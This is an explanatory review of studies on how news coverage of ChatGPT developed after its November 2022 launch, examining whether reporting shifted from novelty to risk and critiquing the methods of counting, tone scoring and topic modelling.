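# Did News Coverage of ChatGPT Shift from Novelty to Risk? What Studies over Time Have Found

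## The claim and what would count as a shift

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a computer program that answers typed questions in fluent prose. OpenAI, an American artificial intelligence (AI) company, opened it to the public on 30 November 2022. The company offered it as a free "research preview" to get users' feedback and learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses (OpenAI, 2022). Within a few days it had over a million users, and by early 2023 newspapers and television covered it regularly.

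A common account is that journalists first treated ChatGPT as a marvel and then as a danger. About six months after the launch, Felix Simon, a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, described a broadly similar pattern in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) article *How the media is covering ChatGPT* (2023). He said reporting on new technologies often follows a hype cycle. A new technology raises expectations, and coverage then splits into extremes, with some people announcing the end of an industry or of democracy and others promising utopia. After a few months, reporters turn to what the technology does in the real world, and the cycle cools. CJR, which also counted stories, saw no sign of cooling yet.

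Unlike the popular account, Simon's puts the utopias and the catastrophes in the same phase and ends in calm rather than alarm. If Simon is right, risk stories should increase early and then decline, whereas the popular account implies that they should keep growing relative to other coverage. Some of the headlines that CJR collected fit neither sequence well, because their writers expressed wonder and alarm at the same time. One introduced ChatGPT as "the scarily intelligent robot who can do your job better than you".

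### Events in the first two years

Any reading of the coverage has to keep a few dates in view.

- **30 November 2022.** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **7 February 2023.** Microsoft (2023) announces a new version of its Bing search engine with a chat function, and calls it a "copilot for the web". Bass (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, describes it as an attempt to gain ground on Google with technology from ChatGPT's maker. Within days journalists are publishing strange conversations with the Bing chatbot.
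- **22 March 2023.** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, publishes an open letter that calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Elon Musk is among the signatories.
- **31 March 2023.** Italy's data protection authority announces a temporary ban on ChatGPT, which lasts about four weeks.
- **30 May 2023.** The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, releases a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several AI companies sign it.
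- **1–2 November 2023.** The British government hosts an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.
- **17 November 2023.** OpenAI's board removes the chief executive, Sam Altman, who is back within a week.
- **2024.** The European Union adopts its AI Act, a general law on AI, which enters into force on 1 August.

From March 2023, there were more risk-related events to report, including a letter about AI's dangers, a regulator's ban and a statement about extinction. A newspaper that covered them faithfully would publish more about risk even if its journalists' attitudes had not changed. So even a clear rise in risk stories would not by itself show whether events or a change in attitude caused it.

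### Frame, salience and tone

Researchers who ask how the press covered a subject may be measuring any of three things, and these can move independently of one another.

A *frame* is the angle a story takes, stressing some aspects of a subject and so making it seem a certain kind of issue. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, start from the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition, in which framing something means picking out some aspects of it and making them stand out, to promote a certain view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. *Topic salience* is a topic's share of coverage, as distinct from the number of stories about it. *Tone*, which many studies call sentiment, is how positive or negative the wording is, either across a whole text or towards one named thing in it.

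A story with the invented headline "Brilliant ChatGPT essay fools university examiners" would have education as its topic and risk as its frame, since its point is that students can cheat and get away with it. Its tone towards ChatGPT would be positive, because the headline writer called the essay brilliant. Two researchers could therefore correctly code the story differently. One who codes frames by hand would file it under harm, while one who uses a program to score the wording about ChatGPT could well file it under praise.

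Salience is a topic's share of coverage, so it can't be measured from a single headline. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 ChatGPT stories in January, 10 of them about education, and 400 in March, 20 of them about education. The number of education stories has doubled, but their share has fallen from 10% to 5%. Total ChatGPT coverage grew so much in the first months that nearly every kind of story, including stories about risk, became more numerous for a while. Only shares can show whether one kind gained on the others.

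### Why anyone expected a turn

Three older theories of public attention lie behind the expectation that wonder gives way to worry.

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first, only experts or interest groups care about a bad social condition. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who also become euphorically confident that society can fix the problem quickly. People gradually learn what a fix would cost and who profits from things as they are. Interest then declines as some people grow discouraged, others suppress the threatening thought and others get bored, usually just as a newer issue is arriving. In the final stage, the subject gets a low level of attention with occasional revivals, though still more than it had before the public became alarmed. Downs was writing about poverty, racism and smog, and he restricted the cycle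 to problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful few, and have no intrinsic excitement or have lost it. A chatbot that millions of people try for fun fits that last condition poorly. His prediction that attention rises sharply and then declines carries over most easily.

The idea of *media hype* concerns newsrooms more than the public. In *From Media Hype to Twitter Storm*, Vasterman (2018) repeats his earlier definition of a hype as a wall-to-wall wave of news that one event triggers and the media's own routines then enlarge. Hans Mathias Kepplinger and Johanna Habermeier found some evidence for this mechanism in 1995, when they compared coverage with events that happen whether or not anyone reports them, such as earthquakes and serious road accidents. After one highly visible case, the media reported similar cases far more often than before.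 In the case of ChatGPT, editors who have run a story about a student who cheated with the chatbot would then treat the next such student as news, along with the professor who comments on it, so reports of cheating can multiply while cheating stays level. But nobody has an independent count of chatbot cheating to compare with the stories, as there is for earthquakes. Vasterman met this difficulty with other socially defined problems and concluded that researchers should study how a news wave builds without trying to judge whether it is out of proportion. His theory gives reason to expect short bursts of coverage around particular events, but not a steady climb.

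The theory of *moral panic* comes closest to predicting that news coverage would become more negative. The sociologist Stanley Cohen used the term in the early 1970s for a rapid rise in concern during which a person, group or thing comes to be seen as a threat to society's values. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, applied it to technology. She compares present-day worries about phones and social media with the work of Mary Preston, a paediatrician who in 1941 judged more than half of the children she had studied to be severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. In Orben's cycle, people first become alarmed, partly because of technological determinism, the belief that technology drives social change and that society can do little to steer it. Politicians then pass the question to scientists, who start over without building on research into earlier technologies.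 Before they have useful answers, a newer technology arrives and the cycle repeats. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, list the marks of a full panic as growing concern, hostility towards the supposed cause, some consensus about the threat, exaggeration of it, and a sudden, fairly short eruption. From this they predicted that news attention to ChatGPT would grow and that reports would then become more negative. They tested both predictions on Dutch news and found no clear sign of a panic.

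None of these theories supports the popular account's claim that marvel came first. In Downs's cycle, alarm and euphoria arrive together. Orben notes that early analyses of the internet were often starkly utopian or starkly dystopian, and she traces both to the same determinism. Simon also places the two extremes side by side. The popular account is therefore a stronger claim about sequence than these theories make, and it needs evidence from the coverage.

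### How the press covered AI before ChatGPT

That evidence needs a baseline, since newspapers had been writing about AI for decades. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) provides the longest series. From the more than three million articles that the *New York Times* published between 1986 and mid-2016, Fast and Horvitz extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mention AI or robots. Three paid raters scored each paragraph from pessimistic to optimistic and marked any specific hope or fear in it. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one across the thirty years. Both kinds multiplied after 2009, so a count of pessimistic articles alone would have shown a sharp rise even though coverage remained mostly optimistic.

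Particular fears did grow within that hopeful coverage. The share of AI articles raising the idea that humans might lose control of AI has more than tripled since the 1980s, and concern about ethics and lost jobs rose as well. The numbers behind these trends are small, however. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of lost control in three decades, and they accepted a label if just one of three raters had applied it. When they checked that rule on stories about military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. A tripling is large enough to hold up despite many such errors, but the smaller rises and falls may not be.

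Chuan and colleagues sampled 399 articles on AI from five American newspapers, published between January 2009 and September 2018. Business and economy was the most common main topic, at 35%, followed by science and technology at 24%, and nearly two-thirds of the articles cited someone from a company. Slightly more articles mentioned a benefit (53%) than a risk (48%). Ethics came up in 8% of the articles from 2017 (about ten) and 27% of those from 2018 (38). Negative articles also became more numerous, especially in 2018. But Chuan and colleagues charted these as counts, and AI coverage of every sort was growing fast, so the chart is weaker evidence of a change in tone than it looks.

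*The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) covered a period closer to ChatGPT's release. It examined 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 in the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and the technology outlets *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. The yearly number of articles peaked in 2018 and then fell, which Nguyen and Hekman interpreted as a possible hype cycle that had already ended. They searched the articles for words connected with four kinds of risk: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and disinformation. More than half of the articles contained such a word, and the proportion grew over the decade. Automated scoring also showed the tone gradually becoming more critical.

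The same scores show how later research could mistake a change in its mix of outlets for a change in the outlets' tone. On a scale where higher means more positive, the *New York Times* averaged −0.15, the *Guardian* −0.02, *Wired* 0.08 and *Gizmodo* 0.32. If a collection includes more *Guardian* articles and fewer from *Gizmodo* over time, its average tone will fall even if neither outlet changes. This is a composition effect, a change in an average caused only by a change in the mix of stories.

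Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, reviewed these and other studies from before the launch and found that they broadly agree. Most describe coverage as positive overall, and a few report a slight negative trend. This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems because the studies draw on overlapping material. The *New York Times* is a source in all three studies described here and the only source in one. If the negative trend is real, it began years before ChatGPT existed, so coverage that is more negative in 2023 than in 2018 may be a continuation of it.

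### Four claims in one

Put in a form that someone could test, the popular account comes to this:

1. *Novelty coverage*, meaning stories whose main point is that ChatGPT is new, surprising or popular, fell as a share of all ChatGPT coverage.
2. *Risk coverage*, meaning stories whose main point is harm or possible harm, from cheating and fraud to job loss or catastrophe, rose as a share.
3. The tone of coverage became more negative.
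4. These changes happened in the months and years after the launch, and not merely between the time before it and the time after.

A fall in novelty coverage is almost inevitable, since no product stays new, so on its own it would be weak evidence for the popular account. Business news, advice on using ChatGPT at work or stories about lawsuits could take the place of novelty stories. The popular account would be right only if risk coverage took up a good part of that space. Tone needs a separate test because, as the invented headline shows, a newspaper can write more about harm in neutral or even admiring language.

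The share of coverage about risk also depends on how stories are counted. The definition above gives every story one main point, but researchers can also count every story that mentions a risk anywhere. In Chuan and colleagues' sample, 22% of the articles discussed only risks, 24% only benefits, 25% both and 29% neither. Under the looser rule, nearly half of the articles count as coverage of risks, and nearly half count as coverage of benefits. Neither rule is wrong, but a figure from one can't be used to check a figure from the other.

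Timing is the main difficulty. Ryazanov and colleagues, for instance, compared articles about AI from the six months before the launch with articles from the six months after it. That design can show that AI coverage differed before and after the launch, but it can't show by itself which way coverage was moving once ChatGPT was out. Suppose, with invented figures, that risk stories made up 20% of AI coverage before the launch and averaged 30% over the following six months. Any of three patterns could produce those averages. The share may have jumped to 30% in December and stayed there. It may have climbed month by month from 20% to 40%, which would match the popular account. Or it may have jumped to 40% at once and then fallen back to 20%, the reverse of the popular account.

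Comparing coverage from before and after ChatGPT's launch is also difficult because the comparison has to use stories about AI in general, and the launch changed what those stories were about. Earlier stories dealt with driverless cars, medical scans and game-playing programs, while many later ones dealt with ChatGPT. This change of subject would by itself cause some difference in frame and tone, even if journalists' view of ChatGPT never changed.

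Testing the account therefore requires a longitudinal study, one that applies the same measure at two or more points in time after November 2022. Two points are barely enough, because if one falls in January 2023 and the other in the week of the extinction statement, a burst of reports about a single event will look like a trend. A monthly series that runs well past the summer of 2023 can distinguish a burst from a real shift by showing whether the share of risk stories drops back or stays high.

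## How much was published, and when

News outlets mentioned ChatGPT immediately but took about two months to cover it heavily. The GDELT Project's *ChatGPT In News Coverage & Search* dates the first mentions in its database of worldwide online news to 30 November 2022, the day of the release. Mentions rose sharply from 4 December, levelled off, and then grew in a nearly straight line from 4 January. Online searches for ChatGPT followed almost the same path but did not peak on 7 December, as news coverage did.

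Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism produced the counts in the CJR article by searching Media Cloud, a database of online news, and an archive of television news. CJR reported that online coverage only really picked up in January and February 2023. Around that time, the media company BuzzFeed said it would use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, and Google announced a competitor called Bard. *ChatGPT sparks media frenzy similar to Bitcoin in 2021*, a summary of the same counts on the technology news site The Decoder, puts the peak on 7 and 8 February. Coverage had already risen to a higher level in late January, when Microsoft announced a $10 billion investment in OpenAI.

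This slow start fits poorly with the popular account that journalists marvelled first and worried later. If that were so, much of the marvelling should fall in December and early January, when they were publishing comparatively few stories. Many readers probably first came across ChatGPT in the news in February, when the big story was the contest between Microsoft and Google. Coverage also peaked six weeks before the open letter calling for a pause and almost four months before the statement on extinction, so neither warning can explain the first surge.

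Television followed a similar timetable, with nearly daily chatbot stories from early 2023. Business channels covered ChatGPT more than general cable news did, and CNBC covered it most. Among the general channels, CNN and Fox News gave it more time than MSNBC. The GDELT Project's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Holding Steady On Business TV News Channels* traces 11.6% of all mentions on six channels to one CNBC programme, *Squawk on the Street*. Combined totals for all the channels therefore include a lot of talk about companies, regardless of how general news channels such as CNN covered chatbots.

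### After the February peak

According to The Decoder, coverage stayed at more than twice its late-January level in the months after the first week of February, and it spiked again when the US Congress held a hearing on AI in May. CJR found that chatbots were by then getting about as much coverage as Bitcoin had in 2021, when its price peaked.

A different collection puts the highest point in May. Yadlin and Marciano (2024), in *Hallucinating a political future*, gathered 16,600 English-language items, published between the launch and October 2023, that had ChatGPT in the headline or as their subject. That is roughly fifty a day. The three busiest days were these:

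- **7 February 2023:** 153 items. The main story was Google's unveiling of Bard.
- **2 May 2023:** 155 items. The main story was that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI research, had left Google to warn of its dangers.
- **16 May 2023:** 171 items. The main story was the testimony of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to Congress.

The two sets of counts draw on different outlets, and Yadlin and Marciano left out stories that mention ChatGPT only in passing. The gap between 153 and 171 is also small enough that a slightly different list of outlets could reverse the order. The three days together account for about 3% of the collection, so they show which events drew the most stories at once, but not whether coverage as a whole turned to risk. Hinton's warning was about danger, and so, in part, was the hearing, where senators wondered whether ChatGPT would prove more like the printing press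 or the atomic bomb.

The search term also affects the curve. The GDELT Project's *OpenAI & ChatGPT Are Fading In The News*, from mid-2023, tracks weekly television mentions of the company and its chatbot. Mentions surged in January and February, fell, rose again in May and then faded. General news channels had largely stopped mentioning them, and online mentions were falling too. Yet the broader terms "generative AI" and "large language models" had become more common on business channels since April and remained common in online news. So the number of stories containing "ChatGPT" can fall while journalists write as much as ever about the technology.

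That could distort a measurement of risk coverage. Suppose journalists writing about regulation and lost jobs switched to "generative AI", while those writing tips for users kept saying "ChatGPT". A collection of articles containing the word "ChatGPT" would then lose risk stories faster than other stories, and the share of risk stories in it would fall even if the press as a whole were publishing just as many warnings.

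There is less evidence on volume in the second year. The GDELT Project's *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (April 2024) describes the company as largely gone from television news. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* (Zafar, 2026) used GDELT records of 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages and found that volume stabilised after the early surge. Dubèl and colleagues tracked Dutch attention from January to October 2023 and found that it rose at first and then gradually fell.

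### Daily counts in China and abroad

In *Buzz Across Borders*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2025) built four collections of items containing the word "ChatGPT", published from 30 November 2022 to 30 November 2023. They tracked the number of items each day and asked what drove it in China, which led the world in online searches for ChatGPT even though people there had only limited access to it.

| Collection | Where the items came from | Items |
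|---|---|---|
| Chinese news | Posts by media accounts on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform | 30,061 |
| Chinese public discussion | Posts by all other Weibo accounts | 226,374 |
| Global news | English-language articles in Media Cloud, from about 1,500 national outlets | 71,457 |
| Global public discussion | Facebook posts | 807,508 |

"Chinese news" here means what outlets posted on Weibo, so it leaves out anything they published only elsewhere. "Global" means mostly English.

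English-language outlets and Facebook users began discussing ChatGPT soon after its release, whereas Chinese outlets and Weibo users paid little attention until late January. Volume then surged in all four collections and reached an early peak in February. About four months later, Chinese attention had fallen to a consistently low level, while global attention stayed high and peaked several more times. This doesn't necessarily contradict the decline in online coverage that GDELT recorded, because coverage can drop well below its February peak and still be far above its December level.

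Chen and colleagues then tested whether the other three series helped to predict the volume of Chinese news. All four series rose steeply in early 2023, and any two series that rise together will look related even if they are unrelated, so comparing the curves directly would have been misleading. To remove the shared trend, they used *differencing*, which replaces each day's count with the change from the day before. Counts of 40, 90 and 70 on three successive days become changes of +50 and −20. The researchers could then test whether an unusual jump in one series tended to come before an unusual jump in another.

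Chen and colleagues put these daily changes into a *vector autoregression*, a set of equations that predicts each series from the recent past of all four. They tried including between one and ten previous days and chose five, using a criterion that rewards a close fit but penalises every extra term. The equation for Chinese news therefore predicts each day's change from twenty earlier figures, the changes in all four series on each of the previous five days.

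A *Granger test* then checks whether including one of those series improves the equation's predictions. For global news, it compares the predictions of Chinese news with and without the five figures for global news. If leaving them out makes the predictions worse by more than chance would explain, researchers say that global news "Granger-causes" Chinese news. The name is misleading, because the test can show only that the past of one series helps to forecast another.

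All three series passed. Weibo discussion had by far the strongest result (p < 0.001), followed by Facebook (p of about 0.013). Global news only just reached the usual threshold of 0.05, with p = 0.050 in one version of the test and 0.048 in the other. If global news had no forecasting value, a result that strong would still occur about one time in twenty. The Weibo test covers ten terms, although five days of one series would supply only five, and Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference.

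Chen and colleagues interpret these results as influence on Chinese news, but shared events could produce the same pattern. When a company makes an announcement on a California afternoon, it is already the next morning in Beijing, so English-language outlets may publish on the 7th and Chinese outlets on the 8th. Global news would then help to forecast Chinese news even if no Chinese editor read English-language sites. Similarly, ordinary Weibo users may react to an event within minutes, while an outlet takes until the next day to post its story. Chen and colleagues also report tests in one direction only, towards Chinese news, so their results don't show how far the outlets' posts prompted the public discussion.

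### Inside the Chinese surge

Chen and colleagues used *burst detection* to find when Chinese coverage took off. This method treats posts as arriving at either a normal rate or one of several higher rates, and uses the gaps between posts to assign a rate to each stretch of time. Every move to a higher rate carries a penalty, so the method makes the move only when the higher rate fits much better, which keeps one busy hour from registering as a major burst. Chen and colleagues chose the period from 27 January to 9 February 2023 based on both the method's output and their own inspection of the graph, so the exact dates are partly a matter of judgement.

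Coverage accelerated during the two-week burst, which contains 2,259 news posts, or about 160 a day. That is roughly double the daily average for the year, but the burst accounts for less than 8% of the Chinese news collection.

Commercial outlets dominated the burst. Cailian Press, a financial news platform, posted the most items (80), followed by Sina Tech (64), and no Communist Party or central traditional outlet was among the top ten. Much of the excitement was about China's own answer to ChatGPT. On 7 February, Sina Tech posted about ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese search company Baidu, and noted that Baidu's shares had risen by nearly 6%. The post drew 6,602 reposts. At least in these widely shared posts, the story was more about technological rivalry and money than about a marvel or a danger.

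Chen and colleagues also found a good deal of copying. Weibo hashtags are often as long as headlines, and outlets repeatedly used the same ones. Three of the ten most reposted items came from different outlets but had practically the same content and the same video. This looks like the self-reinforcing news wave that Vasterman described. However, Chen and colleagues examined copying only during the surge. Outlets may share hashtags and company videos just as often in quiet weeks, so it's hard to say how much the copying contributed to the surge.

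### More stories or a larger share

When coverage grows this much, raw counts of risk stories are nearly useless as evidence of a shift. If outlets published 500 ChatGPT stories in December and 3,000 in February, and 20% were about risk in both months, the number of risk stories would rise from 100 to 600 even though coverage had not shifted toward risk.

Counts can also hide a shift toward risk when overall coverage of ChatGPT falls. If output drops from 3,000 stories to 1,000 in the summer and the risk share doubles from 20% to 40%, the number of risk stories still falls from 600 to 400.

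*The Impact of ChatGPT on Journalism* (Sidorenko-Bautista, Cabezas-Clavijo and colleagues, 2024) used Media Cloud data from outlets in 14 countries to chart ChatGPT stories both as a number and as a proportion of all news. The proportion accounts for outlets publishing less on some days than on others. It measures how prominent ChatGPT was in the news, but testing the popular account of a shift from novelty to risk requires the proportion of ChatGPT stories that were about risk.

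Even a large total may depend heavily on one source. In a separate search of the ProQuest database, Sidorenko-Bautista and colleagues found 18,532 news items about ChatGPT in connection with journalism, media or communication. A single news service, CE Noticias Financieras, published 6,164 items, a third of that total. A change in that service's output could alter the overall trend even if every other outlet's output stayed the same.

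Chen and colleagues measured the share of ChatGPT coverage that fell under each topic. Two of them read Chinese and global articles and listed typical words for six topics. The team then ran a topic model that started from these lists and assigned each article to one of the six topics or to "other". After they removed very rare and very common words, 22,635 Chinese items and 58,360 global ones remained.

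| Topic | Chinese news | Global news |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 10.0% | 11.4% |
| Concerns (ethical and legal issues) | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Finance | 11.1% | 13.8% |
| Chinese technology companies | 18.5% | 14.9% |
| US technology companies | 17.4% | 14.6% |
| Education | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| Other | 19.1% | 14.1% |

Global outlets wrote more about concerns than Chinese outlets did, but only by two percentage points. With this many articles, even a small difference is statistically significant. The global figures are also suspiciously even. Each is within three percentage points of 14.3%, the share each of the seven categories would have if coverage were split equally. Coverage may have been that evenly divided, but a model that separated the topics poorly could produce much the same result. Chen and colleagues warn that their choice of starting words may have biased the topics.

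The "concerns" category, at 14.9%, probably leaves out many stories whose main point was harm. A story about students cheating could end up under education, and one about Italy's ban under regulation.

The larger problem is that Chen and colleagues counted articles by day but reported topics only for the whole year. They had a publication date and a topic for each article, so they could have calculated the share of concerns for each month. The share was 14.9% for the year, but it could have risen or fallen steadily over that time.

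## Studies of a single period and why they cannot show change

The yearly topic shares that Chen and colleagues reported describe one period as a whole and don't measure change within it. Five other studies have the same limitation. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (Karanouh, 2023) scored the tone of headlines from the first four months after the launch. *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’* (Roe and Perkins, 2023) sorted British headlines by theme. *The Narrative Construction of Generative AI Efficacy by the Media* (Sun, Ünlü and Johri, 2025) deals with ChatGPT in American higher education. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared the AI harms that news outlets in six countries reported. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined three American newspapers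 during a year that ended before ChatGPT's release.

| Study | Period | Material | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karanouh | 23 November 2022 to 29 March 2023 | 10,902 English-language headlines on AI or ChatGPT, cut to 7,989 | 43% positive, 38% neutral, 19% negative |
| Roe and Perkins | 1 January to 30 May 2023 | 671 UK headlines on AI or ChatGPT | 37% about "impending danger" |
| Sun and colleagues | November 2022 to October 2024 | 198 US articles | 65% positive, 35% negative |
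| Allaham and colleagues | January 2022 to October 2024 | 12,385 articles that report a harm from AI | 36% on social, economic or environmental harm, 33% on malicious use |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 1 July 2021 to 30 June 2022 | 208 articles on AI | 46% stress benefits, 37% stress costs |

### What the percentages measure

The two studies of headlines measured different things, tone and theme, and used very different methods, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Karanouh counted more than twice as many positive headlines as negative ones, whereas danger was the largest theme in Roe and Perkins's sample.

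Karanouh used VADER, a program designed for social media posts, which scores a text by its positive and negative words. As a check, Karanouh labelled the headlines containing "job" by hand and counted nearly twice as many negative ones as VADER had. VADER had labelled "Meet ChatGPT, the artificial intelligence chat bot that could take your job" as positive. The only word in it that seems positive is "intelligence", which is part of the technology's name. If VADER often made that kind of mistake, the true balance was less favourable than 43% to 19%. The search also covered AI in general, and at least three-quarters of the headlines don't contain "ChatGPT".

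Roe and Perkins drew six themes from patterns they found in the headlines, rather than using fixed categories. The most common theme after "impending danger" was explanations of what the technology is or does (26%), followed by positive capabilities (13%) and negative capabilities (11%). Negative capabilities covered mistakes and failures that had already happened, such as "Cleverest chatbot flunks French philosophy exam". Counting those headlines as risk coverage would raise the total from 37% to 48%, but that is probably too generous, since a chatbot that fails an exam harms nobody. Editors also write headlines to attract readers, so the articles may have been calmer.

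Sun and colleagues measured tone with a program trained on 21 hand-labelled articles and tested on only nine more, of which it classified eight correctly. It could label an article only positive or negative, not neutral. More than a quarter of the articles came from outlets affiliated with universities, which may prefer to show their institutions coping well. The 65% positive figure is therefore weak evidence even about education coverage, and it can't represent coverage of ChatGPT in general.

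A topic model sorted the same 198 articles into six topics. The largest was policy, curriculum and teaching (39%), while admissions and academic integrity accounted for only 7%. Here too, stories about cheating could be counted under another topic. For example, the policy topic included a story about students cleared of using AI to cheat.

Allaham and colleagues retrieved 31,252 articles on AI from outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to help identify the 12,385 that reported at least one negative impact and sort the impacts into seven categories. About 40% of the retrieved articles therefore mentioned a harm somewhere, which is the looser of the two ways to count risk coverage. The percentages for particular harms are all shares of those 12,385 articles, so they might not have changed even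 if articles about harm had doubled as a share of AI coverage.

The 208 articles that Vicsek and colleagues coded contained little grand language about AI. Disappointment was more common than hype, just over half of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, and only five raised the fear of massive job losses. These findings do not describe how the press covered ChatGPT, because although the study came out in 2026, the last of the coded articles appeared five months before the launch. Vicsek and colleagues also counted articles from 2010 to 2024 and found a surge in 2023, but that count does not show what the later articles said.

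### How one average can hide opposite trends

Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 ChatGPT stories a month for three months. If the share about risk rises from 10% to 30% to 50%, 90 of the 300 stories are about risk, and the pooled share is 30%. If the share falls from 50% to 30% to 10%, the pooled share is the same. A study that reports only the pooled share therefore can't distinguish the rise from the fall, and neither can a before-and-after comparison that treats the three months as one period.

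An equal number of stories each month is unrealistic because ChatGPT coverage grew so fast in early 2023. Suppose instead the newspaper publishes 100, 200 and 600 stories in the three months, with the same monthly shares as before.

| Share about risk in each month | Pooled share with 100 stories every month | Pooled share with 100, 200 and 600 stories |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 50% | 90 of 300 (30%) | 370 of 900 (41%) |
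| 30%, 30%, 30% | 90 of 300 (30%) | 270 of 900 (30%) |
| 50%, 30%, 10% | 90 of 300 (30%) | 170 of 900 (19%) |

The pooled share now depends mostly on the third month, which supplies two-thirds of the stories. Averaging the three monthly shares would correct for this by counting each month equally. Both the rising and the falling series would then average 30% again, but the average would not show which one rose and which one fell. A reader who saw only the 41% figure could not tell whether the share had risen or had been 41% every month.

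Roe and Perkins's study of British headlines illustrates the problem. They collected 38 headlines from January, 133 from February, 127 from March, 178 from April and 195 from May, so April and May supplied 56% of the sample. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and Sam Altman's testimony to Congress were both in the news in May, and the *Telegraph*'s report of that testimony is among the headlines they quote to illustrate "impending danger".

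Overall, 248 of the 671 headlines were about danger. The published figures would fit either a rise in that share from 20% in January to March to about 50% in April and May, or a fall from 50% to about 27%. Roe and Perkins tagged every headline with its month and gave nearly all of them a theme, so they could have reported the share for each month, but they broke the themes down only by newspaper.

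December 2022 is the most important month for testing whether coverage began with wonder, but it has little weight in Karanouh's totals. Karanouh counted 173 headlines for the last days of November, 748 for December and 2,716 for February. November and December together supplied at most 12% of the headlines, so the overall balance of tone would have hardly changed whether December's coverage was delighted or fearful.

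Of the five studies, only Karanouh's publishes a monthly measure of content, a chart of the tone of the headlines. The chart could reveal a large swing in tone between December and March, but little more, because it shows VADER's labels for AI headlines of every kind, and Karanouh neither describes a trend in it nor tests for one. It also ends a week after the open letter that called for a pause in AI training.

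Sun and colleagues also calculated monthly tone but reported only an average for each topic. Monthly figures would have been unreliable anyway, because 198 articles spread over 24 months and six topics average fewer than two per topic per month. The topic of jobs had ten articles in two years, so it had none in at least 14 of the months.

A single outlet can dominate a pooled figure, just as a single month can. The *Wall Street Journal* supplied 100 of the 208 articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied, and it was the most favourable of their three newspapers. If each newspaper counted equally, benefits would lead costs by less than two percentage points instead of nine.

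### Before and after the window

A study of a single period has no baseline, however accurate its measurements. To judge whether 37% is high, one would need to know the share of British AI headlines that were about danger in an earlier year, such as 2021, coded in the same way. Roe and Perkins compared their results with an earlier study of British AI coverage, which also found sensationalism. But that study coded whole articles and used different categories, so it can't provide a comparable percentage.

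Allaham and colleagues had a baseline in their own data, since 11 of the 34 months they covered came before ChatGPT's release. But they combined those months with the 23 that followed, so their percentages don't describe either period separately.

The date a study stops collecting also limits what it can show. Karanouh's headlines stop two days before Italy announced its ban on ChatGPT. Roe and Perkins stopped collecting on 30 May 2023, the day the statement on AI extinction risk was published, and May was their busiest month. Both studies therefore describe an early phase in which coverage was still growing. If the press later lost interest in catastrophe and turned to lawsuits or office software, as Felix Simon's account of the hype cycle would suggest, neither study could have detected it. Roe and Perkins found that British headlines from January to May 2023 were often about danger, which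 does not establish that the British press covers ChatGPT as a danger in general.

Later researchers have read more into these results than they show. Roe and Perkins examined no coverage from before ChatGPT's launch, and they call their study a "temporal snapshot" and ask for longitudinal research. Yet Vicsek and colleagues cite it among the studies suggesting that concerns and risks have received greater emphasis since the launch than before it.

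Comparing two snapshots from different teams is not a reliable substitute for a baseline. Karanouh's sample runs to March 2023 and is 19% negative, while Roe and Perkins's runs to May and is 37% about danger. This difference does not show that alarm doubled within two months, because both samples include January, February and March, and the teams used different outlets and measures. In Karanouh's own check on the "job" headlines, switching from a program to a human reader nearly doubled the negative count, so the method alone might account for the whole gap.

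Another pairing seems to show the opposite, that nothing changed, but only because two figures happen to match. In the year before ChatGPT, 37% of the American articles that Vicsek and colleagues coded stressed costs, and Roe and Perkins reported the same percentage for danger in 2023. "Costs" in the American study include clumsy or unreliable software, which has little to do with impending danger, and the coders read whole articles, not only headlines.

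The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* mentions the alarm in British headlines alongside a review of 30 studies of AI coverage, most of which found largely positive evaluations. The contrast shows that findings vary, but it cannot establish a change over time, because the studies differ in country, outlets and method as well as in date.

### What snapshots do well

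Studying a single period lets researchers read articles closely. Vicsek and colleagues had three trained graduate students code each article on 40 variables. The coders' agreement was generally above 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The variables included whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, 71% stressed benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake.

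This doesn't prove that the sources caused the tone. A reporter who covers a product launch will probably quote the maker and write a favourable story in any case. Still, the link suggests one way coverage could become more critical without any journalist changing their mind. Of the 35 articles that cited politicians or government sources, 22 stressed costs. If hearings and new laws led reporters to quote more politicians in 2023, stories about costs might have become more common for that reason alone. A program that scores only the tone of an article would not detect the link between sources and tone.

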